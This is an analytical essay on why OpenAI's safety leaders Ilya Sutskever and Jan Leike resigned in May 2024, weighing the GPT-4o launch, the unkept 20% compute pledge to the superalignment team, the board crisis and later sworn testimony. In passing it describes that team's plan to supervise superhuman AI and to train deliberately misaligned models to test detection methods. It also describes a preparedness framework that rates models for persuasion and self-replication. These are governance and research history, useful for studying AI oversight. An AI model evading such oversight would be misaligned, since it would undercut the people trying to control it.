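# The GPT-4o launch and the May 2024 resignations of OpenAI's safety leaders

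## OpenAI's safety team, the GPT-4o launch and the question they raise

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, presented a new AI model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. The model could hold a spoken conversation at close to human speed. Within two days, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving the company. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, ran the superalignment team with Leike. The team was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people. Later that week Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

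His phrase sums up the "safety versus products" account, the claim that the safety leaders left because OpenAI put releasing products ahead of safety work. That account could be true even if the GPT-4o launch had nothing to do with either resignation, though the launch's timing that week makes it easy to read his phrase as a comment on GPT-4o.

### A nonprofit with products to sell

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can compete with people at a wide variety of tasks, benefits all of humanity. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, the chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled that in its early days OpenAI "did not contemplate products" or a business model.

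By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had realised that the research would need a great deal of money. They created a subsidiary that could take outside investment but capped the profits, partly to keep control over the technology's effects on society (Fortune, 2023). The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and this was still the arrangement in spring 2024. In October 2025 the subsidiary changed to a more ordinary share structure, still under the nonprofit's control, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

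Microsoft had by then put billions of dollars into the for-profit arm, which needed more. Altman said in May 2024 that he was prepared to burn billions every year in pursuit of AGI but had to keep the funding coming. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that this meant constantly delivering results ahead of rivals like Google. Google, Anthropic and Cohere had all recently released models that they said matched or beat GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of the previous year, on certain benchmarks. OpenAI also held its presentation one day before Google's annual developer conference (Fortune, 2024).

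### What OpenAI showed on 13 May

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", and the main technical advance was in how the model handled speech. ChatGPT already had a Voice Mode, but it used a chain of three models. The first turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because the middle model read and wrote only text, it could not pick up a speaker's tone or background noise, and it could not laugh or sing in return.

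GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single neural network trained on text, images and sound together. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives an average response time to speech of 320 milliseconds and a fastest of 232, similar to the gaps in human conversation. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said during the livestream that the model would be free for all users, with higher limits for paying users, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT* (2024).

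OpenAI rated GPT-4o level with GPT-4 Turbo, a model it already sold, on English text and computer code, and better at other languages, images and sound. For outside developers, it was twice as fast at half the price. OpenAI described the model as a step "in the direction of practical usability", which seems fair. GPT-4o's reasoning would have done little to alarm someone whose main fear was AI far cleverer than people, but its launch was a very clear example of a company putting its effort into products.

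OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image features that day but held back the new Voice Mode it had demonstrated, promising paying subscribers an early version "in the coming weeks". It wrote that it still had work to do on infrastructure, usability and safety. Fortune reported that the audio frequently cut out during the live demonstration while the researchers were speaking. OpenAI also announced a safety rating of "medium" for the model, the highest at which its own rules allowed a release, and the testing behind that rating was later disputed.

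### Two teams and two meanings of "safety"

"Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend. OpenAI founded the superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to solve alignment for systems much smarter than people. Leike and Sutskever explained the difficulty in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Developers currently steer their models with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which depend on people supervising the system. People will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are, so these methods will fail for the systems where they matter most.

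Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to run its research at scale. To trust the automated researcher, the team would first need ways for AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, as well as automated searches for problematic behaviour and for warning signs inside the network. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods detected them.

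The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The plan depended on computing power because the automated research would run on it. A half-dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share.

The preparedness team had a different job. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry to test the company's most advanced models for dangerous abilities. There were four areas of concern:

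- persuasion
- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- the ability of a model to act and copy itself without human help

Mądry described the team's work to a US Senate forum that December as "research, evaluations, monitoring, and forecasting of catastrophic risk." He also called it just one piece of the company's approach to safety (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*).

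OpenAI published the rules for this testing twelve days later in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. Testers rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each area, once before safeguards and once after, and the highest rating in any area becomes the overall rating. OpenAI may release a model only if its overall rating with safeguards is medium or low. GPT-4o was rated medium for persuasion and low in every other area. A medium rating for persuasion means that a model can write about as persuasively as a typical human author, such as the writer of an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high rating means that it can persuade as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country.

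A third group, Safety Systems, dealt with models already in use, as The Decoder explained at the time. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, but OpenAI denied this.

When people at OpenAI talked about "safety" in 2024, they could mean two different activities. In testing before release, testers check whether an existing model could help somebody do great harm if the public had it, and their findings determine whether the company may release it. Superalignment research concerns systems that nobody has built, and no launch date depends on its results. OpenAI made this distinction itself when it founded the superalignment team, whose work it described as additional to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safe.

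A rushed launch directly affects testing, because if managers set the date first, testers have to fit their work into the time left. The effect on superalignment research is indirect. Chips used to run ChatGPT are not available for alignment experiments, and GPT-4o gave everyone on the free version access to a GPT-4-level model. The net effect on computing capacity is unclear, though, because OpenAI had also spent two years making its models more efficient. Launches also take up managers' and engineers' attention. And a researcher who watches the company hurry its tests of a fairly harmless chatbot may conclude that it would do the same with a dangerous system.

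Even firm proof that GPT-4o's tests were hurried would not by itself explain why Leike or Sutskever resigned, because running those tests was not their team's job. But under the framework, preparedness staff were to consult the superalignment team, among others, about safeguards and risk ratings, so the two men may well have known how the testing went.

### The board crisis of November 2023

Sutskever and Altman had fallen out publicly six months before the launch. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman as chief executive. Helen Toner, another board member at the time, later testified that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. She said it concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

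Sutskever testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He compiled a 52-page document to build the case against Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a memo to the board, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

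Altman's firing lasted only days. Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and most of them threatened to quit. Sutskever then changed sides and backed Altman's return. He testified that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). After Altman came back, Sutskever was barely visible in public until he resigned.

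Reuters reported during the crisis that Altman's firing might have had to do with a secret research project, and "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain among people who follow AI. Later testimony from Toner and Sutskever gives that theory little support, since both attributed the firing mainly to Altman's conduct. They testified more than two years after the event, in a bitter lawsuit, but Sutskever had made the same complaint in a 2023 memo.

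### Three readings of the launch

There are three possible explanations for the timing of the launch and the resignations. On the trigger reading, the launch caused the resignations. On the symptom reading, both came from a longer shift at OpenAI towards products. On the coincidence reading, the resignations had other causes and coincided with the launch by chance.

Under the trigger reading, the researcher would not have resigned in May if OpenAI had delayed GPT-4o until the autumn. Under the symptom reading, he would have left at about the same time despite the delay, because the conditions he objected to would still have been there. He would have stayed only if OpenAI had never shifted towards products. Under the coincidence reading, he would have left even without that shift.

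Nobody can run these experiments, so the evidence has to come from what people wrote and said, and when. The dates alone are not enough to choose between the three readings, since a resignation the day after a launch fits all of them. Someone who had already decided to leave could also have waited until the launch was over. The launch would then have affected when they announced the decision but not caused it, and the coincidence reading would still be right.

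The claim that the launch triggered the resignations needs evidence specific to GPT-4o. A message from April or early May objecting to the release would be strong evidence, as would a colleague's testimony that Leike or Sutskever had meant to stay before the launch plans became clear. The launch could also count as a trigger if it added to earlier grievances, as long as the person would have stayed without it. Signs that either man had decided to leave before OpenAI settled on the launch would count heavily against the claim, as would a detailed list of grievances that didn't mention the model.

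The symptom reading depends on a pattern over time. Complaints about computing power, staffing or priorities that went back many months would support it, especially if they fitted earlier launches just as well. So would departures of safety researchers for similar reasons before GPT-4o appeared. The reading would be much weaker if the superalignment team had been getting what it asked for while the product side grew, or if the quarrel was with one person and had little to do with how the company divided its resources.

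Of the three explanations, coincidence is the easiest to assert and the hardest to prove, because it means only that the resignation had some other cause. It becomes convincing when there is a specific alternative, such as a new project, a personal falling-out or a departure agreed long before. If the person leaving clearly said that products had crowded out safety, that counts against coincidence, unless there is reason to think he was hiding a private motive.

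The answer may differ for the two men. Leike made just such a statement, which makes coincidence less likely in his case. He wrote of "products" in the plural, which fits a long-running complaint slightly better than an objection to one launch, but doesn't settle the matter. Coincidence is more plausible for Sutskever, because he had tried to remove Altman six months before GPT-4o appeared. That conflict offers a specific alternative explanation for his departure, though not a purely personal one. In the same testimony he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and The Star reported that he counted creating safe AGI among those goals.

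## The order of events in May 2024 and what timing can show

The resignations became public over four days, from Tuesday 14 May to Friday 17 May 2024, during a busy spring for OpenAI's commercial business. The table below lists them alongside the company's main product and partnership announcements of May and June. Deals appear under the day the companies announced them.

| Date (2024) | Event |
| --- | --- |
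| 6 May | Partnership with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers |
| 7 May | Licensing deal with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith |
| 13 May | OpenAI presents GPT-4o |
| 14 May | Google opens its developer conference, I/O |
| 14 May | OpenAI announces that Sutskever is leaving; hours later Leike posts "I resigned" |
| 16 May | Leike's last day; OpenAI announces a deal for Reddit's content |
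| 17 May | Leike posts his long thread; Bloomberg reports the end of the superalignment team |
| 19 May | OpenAI withdraws Sky, the ChatGPT voice heard in the GPT-4o demonstration |
| 22 May | Licensing deal with News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal |
| 29 May | Licensing deals with Vox Media and The Atlantic |
| 10 June | Apple announces that it will build ChatGPT into its devices |
| 19 June | Sutskever announces his new company, Safe Superintelligence |
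| 27 June | Licensing deal with Time magazine |

### Four days in May

Sutskever's exit came a little over a day after the launch. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported it at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time on the Tuesday. Google's I/O conference had opened several hours earlier, so the news came closer to that opening than to the launch of GPT-4o. Yet nobody supposes that the conference caused his exit.

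Leike's announcement that evening was two words long, and he didn't give his reasons until Friday. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) quotes his Friday thread, in which he wrote "Yesterday was my last day", so his last day was 16 May. Altman replied the same day that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". On Saturday, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another co-founder, issued a statement from himself and Altman.

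Bloomberg reported on the same Friday that OpenAI had dissolved the ten-month-old superalignment team and would fold its work into the company's wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). CNBC's source said that some members were moving to other teams. These reports came after the team's two leaders had announced their exits, but that doesn't show that the exits led to the break-up, because OpenAI may have made the decision earlier. If the company's leaders had already decided in April to break up the team, that decision could have been a reason for leaving.

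Most of the commercial announcements came too late to have prompted either resignation directly. The biggest was the deal to bring ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to Apple's phones and computers, which OpenAI announced almost four weeks after Leike left. But deals of that size take a long time to negotiate, so the list is a fair guide to what OpenAI's management was working on that spring. It fits the symptom reading, but it also fits the coincidence reading, because a company can sign many contracts while its scientists leave for other reasons.

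### Sutskever's six-month absence

Sutskever had effectively stopped working at OpenAI months before he resigned. The New York Times' *OpenAI's Chief Scientist and Co-Founder Is Leaving the Company* reports that he remained an employee after the board crisis of November 2023 but "never returned to work". His position had been unsettled since Altman's return. In a message to staff that OpenAI published at the time, Altman wrote that Sutskever would leave the board and that they "are discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI".

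Those discussions don't seem to have led to a role. Moon (2024) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* that Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, took over Sutskever's responsibilities after the crisis. If so, Pachocki was already doing the job when he was promoted to chief scientist on 14 May.

The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, pointed out that Sutskever had been away since Altman's return but that OpenAI announced his resignation only the day after the launch. The announcement date is therefore weak evidence of when he decided to go. He could have decided at any time during his absence of nearly six months, and a decision in December would have left the same public record as one in May.

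OpenAI and Sutskever probably agreed on his departure days or weeks before the GPT-4o launch on 13 May. By the evening of the 14th, the company had a successor in place, and Altman had written to all staff that Sutskever had "something personally meaningful he is going to go work on" (OpenAI, 2024). It is possible but unlikely that OpenAI chose a chief scientist and drafted the statements, and that Sutskever conceived a new project, in the thirty hours or so after the launch.

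That doesn't quite rule out GPT-4o as the trigger, because people inside the company knew about the launch before the public did. According to the Post, OpenAI's leaders were discussing the tight schedule for testing in April. Someone who objected to the release could have resigned over it well before it happened. This possibility matters more for Leike, who was running a team at the company, than for Sutskever, who was not coming to work and had less reason to follow the launch plans closely.

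When Sutskever gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had resigned in May 2024. He answered, "I don't remember, but it sounds within the range," according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy that a user posted on the forum LessWrong. I would treat this as only weak evidence that he didn't quit over GPT-4o. Someone who had would probably remember leaving the day after it came out, but seventeen months had passed, and he also failed to remember many other details that day.

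### The attempt to bring him back

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that Murati and Brockman went to Sutskever's house after he resigned and told him that OpenAI might collapse without him, and that Altman visited as well. Sutskever seriously considered returning. Then Brockman called to withdraw the offer, because the executives could not work out what Sutskever's role would be alongside Pachocki and the other researchers.

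The executives who made the plea were probably less worried about losing Sutskever's work than about who might leave after him. OpenAI had just finished and launched its flagship model in his absence. Leike had resigned within hours of him, and other researchers were posting their dismay.

If the Journal's account is right, it is evidence against the launch as the cause of Sutskever's exit. GPT-4o was already public and nobody was offering to withdraw it, so if he had left because of the release, he would have had little reason to consider returning. The account also makes his plan for a new company look less settled than Altman's message implied, which slightly weakens the idea that he left simply because he had something else to do. The obstacle to his return was his place in the company, which had been a problem since November.

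Other evidence loosely fits the story. In the deposition, Sutskever estimated that he had last spoken to Brockman "maybe a year and a quarter ago", or around July 2024, and to Altman about ten to twelve months before the deposition, so both men were still in touch with him after he resigned. At the trial in May 2026, a lawyer for OpenAI said that Altman and Brockman had tried to repair the relationship but that Sutskever had been estranged from both since 2023, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). There was little time for a reconciliation, since Fortune (2024) was covering his new company by 20 June, five weeks after he left.

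### What Leike's dates add

Leike's case is different because there is no report that he had stopped working. He announced his resignation on a Tuesday and had left by Thursday. He may have decided abruptly, or he may have agreed on a leaving date earlier and kept it quiet. The gap between his decision and his announcement may still have been much shorter than Sutskever's, so the date is a little more informative.

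But the event closest in time to Leike's post was Sutskever's departure. Losing a senior partner could easily have prompted someone who was already unhappy to resign, and Leike wrote that his disagreements with the leadership went back "quite some time". If OpenAI had announced Sutskever's exit in March, Leike might well have resigned then. In that case, he resigned in launch week only because Sutskever left that week.

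### How surprising is the timing?

A rough calculation gives a sense of how often a departure would follow a launch by pure chance. Suppose that a company has *n* major launches a year, and that a departure within *w* days after a launch counts as "just after" it. Then about *n* × *w* of the year's 365 days count. If someone leaves on a day picked at random, the probability of landing on one of them is

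*n* × *w* / 365.

The formula gives 12/365, or about 3%, for six launches a year and a two-day window, and 84/365, or 23%, for twelve launches and a seven-day window. It assumes the windows never overlap. If the twelve launches fell at random, some windows would overlap and the second figure would drop to about 21%.

The chance that a departure would follow soon after a launch by coincidence depends heavily on what counts as a launch. Someone looking for a clash between safety and commerce might just as readily have linked a resignation to a licensing deal. Of the 61 days in May and June 2024, 15 fell one or two days after at least one of the product or partnership announcements in the table, so a departure on a random day in those months would have had about a 25% chance of looking like a response to one of them.

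Still, GPT-4o was a much bigger event than a deal with a magazine publisher, and 3% may seem low enough to rule out chance. That figure applies to the two resignations together because their timing was not independent, whatever connected them. Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, so once Sutskever had announced his exit just after the launch, Leike's was almost bound to come just after it too. Multiplying 3% by itself, to get odds of about one in 900, would therefore be a mistake.

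Even that figure is too low, because people chose the window after seeing the dates. A two-day window looks natural only because the actual gap was one day. If Sutskever had left six days after the launch, commentators would have called it "the same week", and if he had left the day before, they would have called it a protest. Other departures could also have produced a striking match. Hetzner listed three more people who had left that year, one of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. Counting the Sutskever–Leike pair as one departure, there were four chances for a match, which raises the probability of at least one from 3% to about 12%.

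The biggest problem is the assumption that the announcement fell on a random day. A company has good reason to hold bad news until a launch is over, so that the loss of its chief scientist doesn't draw press coverage away from its new product. Suppose OpenAI held back any departure that came up in the two weeks before a launch and announced it just afterwards. Each launch would then account for sixteen days' worth of departures instead of two, and with six launches a year the probability would be 96/365, or 26%. If it held news for a month, the probability would be 53%. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI delayed this announcement, but Sutskever's long absence would have made a delay easy, because he had no daily work to hand over and few colleagues would have noticed any change.

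The 3% figure is the probability of seeing such a date if the launch had nothing to do with the exit, not the probability that the timing was a coincidence. It is useful only when compared with how probable the date is under other explanations. Suppose that a resignation triggered by a launch would come within two days of it half the time. The observed date would then favour the trigger explanation by about fifteen to one if the probability of such a date without a trigger is 3%, but by only two to one if it is the 26% that comes from a two-week delay, which is weak evidence to weigh against six months of absence.

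The same comparison does not support the symptom reading. A slow shift towards products could wear down a researcher's patience over a year or more, but it does not explain why he would leave on a Tuesday in May, the day after a launch, rather than in March or August. On the symptom reading, the closeness of the dates is as accidental as on the coincidence reading, unless the company or the two men chose the timing.

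## The reasons Leike and Sutskever gave for leaving

Three days after he announced his resignation, Leike published his reasons, which were about OpenAI's priorities. Sutskever has said much less about why he left, but he did say that he had a new idea to work on. Neither man gave GPT-4o as a reason for leaving.

### Leike's thread of 17 May

Leike made five complaints in the thread, which he posted on X, formerly Twitter. He gave a rough period for three of them.

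| Complaint | Period Leike gave |
| --- | --- |
| He disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities | "quite some time" |
| The disagreement reached a "breaking point" | None |
| OpenAI was doing too little to prepare for its next generations of models | None |
| His team struggled to get computing power | "the past few months" |
| Safety culture and processes had fallen behind products | "the past years" |

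Only Leike's "breaking point" could refer to a particular event that spring, and he didn't say what the event was. It could have been the GPT-4o release, but it could just as easily have been Sutskever's exit, a refused request for chips or a decision to break up the team.

Leike wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its "bandwidth" preparing for future models, meaning ones more capable than GPT-4o. The neglected topics he listed included security, monitoring and effects on society as well as alignment. Those need staff and managers' attention at least as much as chips, though The Decoder took "bandwidth" to mean computing power. Several of the topics were outside his own team's work, so he was doing more than asking for a bigger budget.

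Leike's best-known line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This was the closest he came to complaining about how OpenAI handled GPT-4o, since "processes" could well include testing models before release. But Goldman and Kahn reported that he was describing "the past years", so the decline can't have started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced four days before his statement.

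Leike didn't name GPT-4o or any other model in his thread. This counts against the idea that the launch triggered his resignation, because the thread was the obvious place to object to the launch. He must have known that "shiny products" would make readers think of GPT-4o, so he probably meant to include it, but as one example of a long-running problem.

He may have held something back. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused would lose the shares they had already earned, and the company could take back the shares of those who signed if they broke the agreement or even admitted that the clause existed. After Vox revealed these terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's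 shares and was changing the paperwork.

It isn't publicly known whether Leike signed, but he criticised the company before Altman disowned the clause, when he had reason to think that doing so might cost him a lot of money. That risk makes his complaints more believable. It also means we can infer less from his silence on a subject, particularly on confidential matters such as test results. Still, caution is a poor explanation for his not mentioning GPT-4o, because someone afraid of the clause would be unlikely to accuse the whole company of neglecting safety for years.

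Leike later joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors (Fortune, 2025), so he could have gained from making OpenAI look careless. But he ended the thread by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture, which someone trying to damage the company would be unlikely to say. Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so Leike can't have objected to products as such, only to the priority OpenAI gave them over safety.

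### The promise of 20%

The complaint about computing power, or "compute", is the easiest to check because OpenAI publicly pledged in July 2023 to give the superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The wording was vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the share. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

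Kahn's six sources, all familiar with the team's work, said it never received close to 20%. The team got its compute from the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" capacity if a new project came up between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Murati and others helped make the decisions.

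These sources were anonymous, and Kahn's article gives the wrong day for Leike's resignation. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, later said publicly that OpenAI had broken the commitment. He said the promise had helped recruit many of the team's researchers. Aschenbrenner had his own quarrel with OpenAI, which had reportedly fired him, but the anonymous sources had little to gain from speaking. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or shares.

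OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, and Altman and Brockman didn't mention the 20% in their reply to Leike. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and they called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

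On that reading, part of the dispute was about how to do safety research. Someone could sincerely believe that studying each new model closely is the best way to learn to control future systems, and give the superalignment team few chips for that reason. That belief would also have suited a company that wanted to keep releasing models. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its compute, or why the company didn't say it had changed its mind.

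In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew repeated the figure but relied on the same investigation, so it doesn't provide independent support.

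The New Yorker's percentage isn't directly comparable with the promise. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the four people seem to have meant a share of everything the company had while the team existed. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled in the meantime, 1% to 2% of the new total would equal 2% to 4% of the old one, which is less than even 5% a year. If capacity had tripled, the range would be 3% to 6%, and OpenAI could have met the 5% version of the promise. For 2% of the new total to equal 20% of the old one, capacity would have had to grow tenfold in about ten months, which is very unlikely.

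OpenAI could therefore have argued that, under the most generous interpretation, it was keeping the promise and would provide most of the compute later. There is no sign that its managers told the team this. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to provide the rest in the fourth year, she could have said so.

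The evidence that the team got far less than 20% is strong, but it is less clear when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said that it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while his other source said that it had been there from the start. Both accounts could be right. When Sutskever stopped coming to work, the team lost the only member who, according to the sources, had enough influence to win arguments over compute.

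The team's shortage of chips from the start is consistent with a company that put products first, but part of the later shortage may have come from Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Altman. If Sutskever had not joined that attempt, Leike might have had more compute in spring 2024 even with the same launches.

### How products can take chips from safety research

A company can leave its safety research short of chips without rushing a launch. Training an AI model and running it for customers both require the same kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). A popular product needs GPUs for as long as people use it, and more as the number of users grows. If there aren't enough for everything, managers have to decide which teams go without.

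They have good reasons to protect the product, because customers notice at once when it slows down, and to protect the training of the next big model, which may take months and lose much of its value if it stops halfway. Research that may pay off in several years is easier to postpone, even if everyone agrees that it matters.

Small changes elsewhere can then have a large effect on research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for its products, 40 for training its next model and 10 for all other research. If product use rises by 10%, to 55, and the company keeps 40 for training and can't get more chips, the compute left for other research falls by half, to 5 units.

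The quarterly budgets and flex requests that Kahn describes could easily work like this. Flex capacity is whatever the regular budget has left over, and a busy product leaves less. The superalignment team suffered more than most teams would have, because it wanted to do very large-scale research. In December 2023 it published a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. But one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

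If this is what happened, delaying GPT-4o until the autumn would have done little to help Leike. ChatGPT would still have needed chips, and GPT-4o might even have used fewer per conversation than the model it replaced. The shortage came from having a very popular product at all, which supports the symptom reading but not the trigger reading.

Nobody has shown publicly where the chips went, which weakens Leike's explanation. The New Yorker reported that the team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, and that OpenAI disputes this. The company may have used much of that hardware to train more capable models. In that case, Leike's team would have been just as short of compute, but it would be slightly misleading to blame "products". Training models and developing products are hard to separate at a company that sells its best models.

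### What Sutskever said in public and under oath

Sutskever gave no hint of a dispute in his farewell post, which Fortune reproduced. He called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati.

Sutskever's farewell was probably just polite. Six months earlier, he had recommended that the board fire Altman, and he confirmed in his deposition that he had also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman. He could have changed his mind about both men while he was away from the office, but at the trial in May 2026 he said that Altman's conduct had been harmful to any grand goal, including safe AGI.

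Polite farewells were normal that week. *OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the farewell posts, including Brockman's tribute to Sutskever as "an artist" whose "vision and gusto are infectious". Leike's bare "I resigned" stands out among them. The exit agreements also gave departing employees a strong reason to be polite. Sutskever's friendly message is therefore very weak evidence that he was content, since an angry scientist with valuable shares would be expected to write one too.

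Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company", as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported. Musk's lawyer didn't ask what the vision was or why OpenAI didn't suit it, and moved straight on to the value of Sutskever's shares. When the lawyer later asked about the purpose of the new company, Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever said it was to do "a new and different kind of research".

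The answer fits what Altman told staff in May 2024, that Sutskever was leaving for a personally meaningful project. This is the best direct evidence for the coincidence reading in his case. But a new vision doesn't necessarily explain why he couldn't pursue it at OpenAI. OpenAI had far more money and computing power than any start-up, so there must have been some advantage in leaving.

Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, from June 2024, suggests why Sutskever left OpenAI. He and his two co-founders wrote that the company would build only safe superintelligence, with "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". They also said its business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. People who found a company usually stress what they disliked about their last one, so product cycles may well have been part of Sutskever's reason for leaving. Management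 overhead was apparently another part, and after November 2023 he had plenty of reason to dislike OpenAI's management.

At the trial, Sutskever said the superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He clearly cared about the team, but that doesn't show that he left because OpenAI neglected it. According to some reports, he led it remotely after the board crisis, but Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing it after late November and no access to its work. If so, he would have known about the later refusals only secondhand.

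Other people have said more about Sutskever's reasons than he has. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised his doctorate, told Bloomberg in June 2024 that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety and people like Altman didn't. Fortune (2023) had reported the day after Altman's firing that the two men differed over how quickly to commercialise AI. Both accounts support the products explanation, but Hinton didn't work at OpenAI, and outsiders knew very little about the causes of the firing when the Fortune article came out.

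Sutskever also had money at stake when he testified. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that he told the court his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission for profit. If Sutskever had said he left because OpenAI put products ahead of safety, he would have strengthened Musk's case against a company he partly owned.

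In the deposition, he also said OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, because "I don't know who else it would be". Companies often pay legal costs for former executives, so this isn't suspicious in itself. The shares matter more, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth when he left.

Sutskever gave damaging evidence about Altman, knowing that Altman still ran the company, so he wasn't simply protecting OpenAI. *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, nonetheless judged his testimony favourable to OpenAI, partly because he explained why it had needed more funding. He may have believed what he said. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) quoted him as saying that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", and reported that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. He could have distrusted Altman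 and wanted to work elsewhere without thinking that raising money had been a betrayal.

Sutskever's sworn answer deserves some weight because it fits what he and Altman said at the time. But he had reasons not to mention a dispute over products, and nobody asked him about one. His answer shows that he had a new project in mind, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's priorities made him want to pursue it somewhere else.

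### Whether loss of trust is a separate explanation

In May 2024, Vox offered another explanation, that safety staff had lost trust in Altman, especially after the board crisis. Kahn reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left, said he quit because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and doubted it could handle AGI responsibly.

Distrust of the chief executive could be a rival to the products explanation. A chief executive can mislead people about matters unrelated to products, and staff can distrust him even if their team has all the chips it wants. An honest chief executive could also tell the safety team openly that products come first.

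In Leike's case, though, the two explanations overlap. The 20% promise was a decision about resources, and when OpenAI didn't keep it, the team had both fewer chips and less reason to believe the next promise. Trust matters for research with a four-year plan because researchers have little reason to put up with a lean first year if they don't believe the compute will arrive by the fourth. Leike told the New Yorker that the promise "was a pretty effective retention tool," which suggests that breaking it would push people to leave.

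There is also direct evidence that Leike doubted Altman's word before the GPT-4o launch. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported Altman's plan to raise five to seven trillion dollars for a chip venture. According to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, many employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. This episode took place three months before the launch and concerned the company's commercial ambitions, not GPT-4o.

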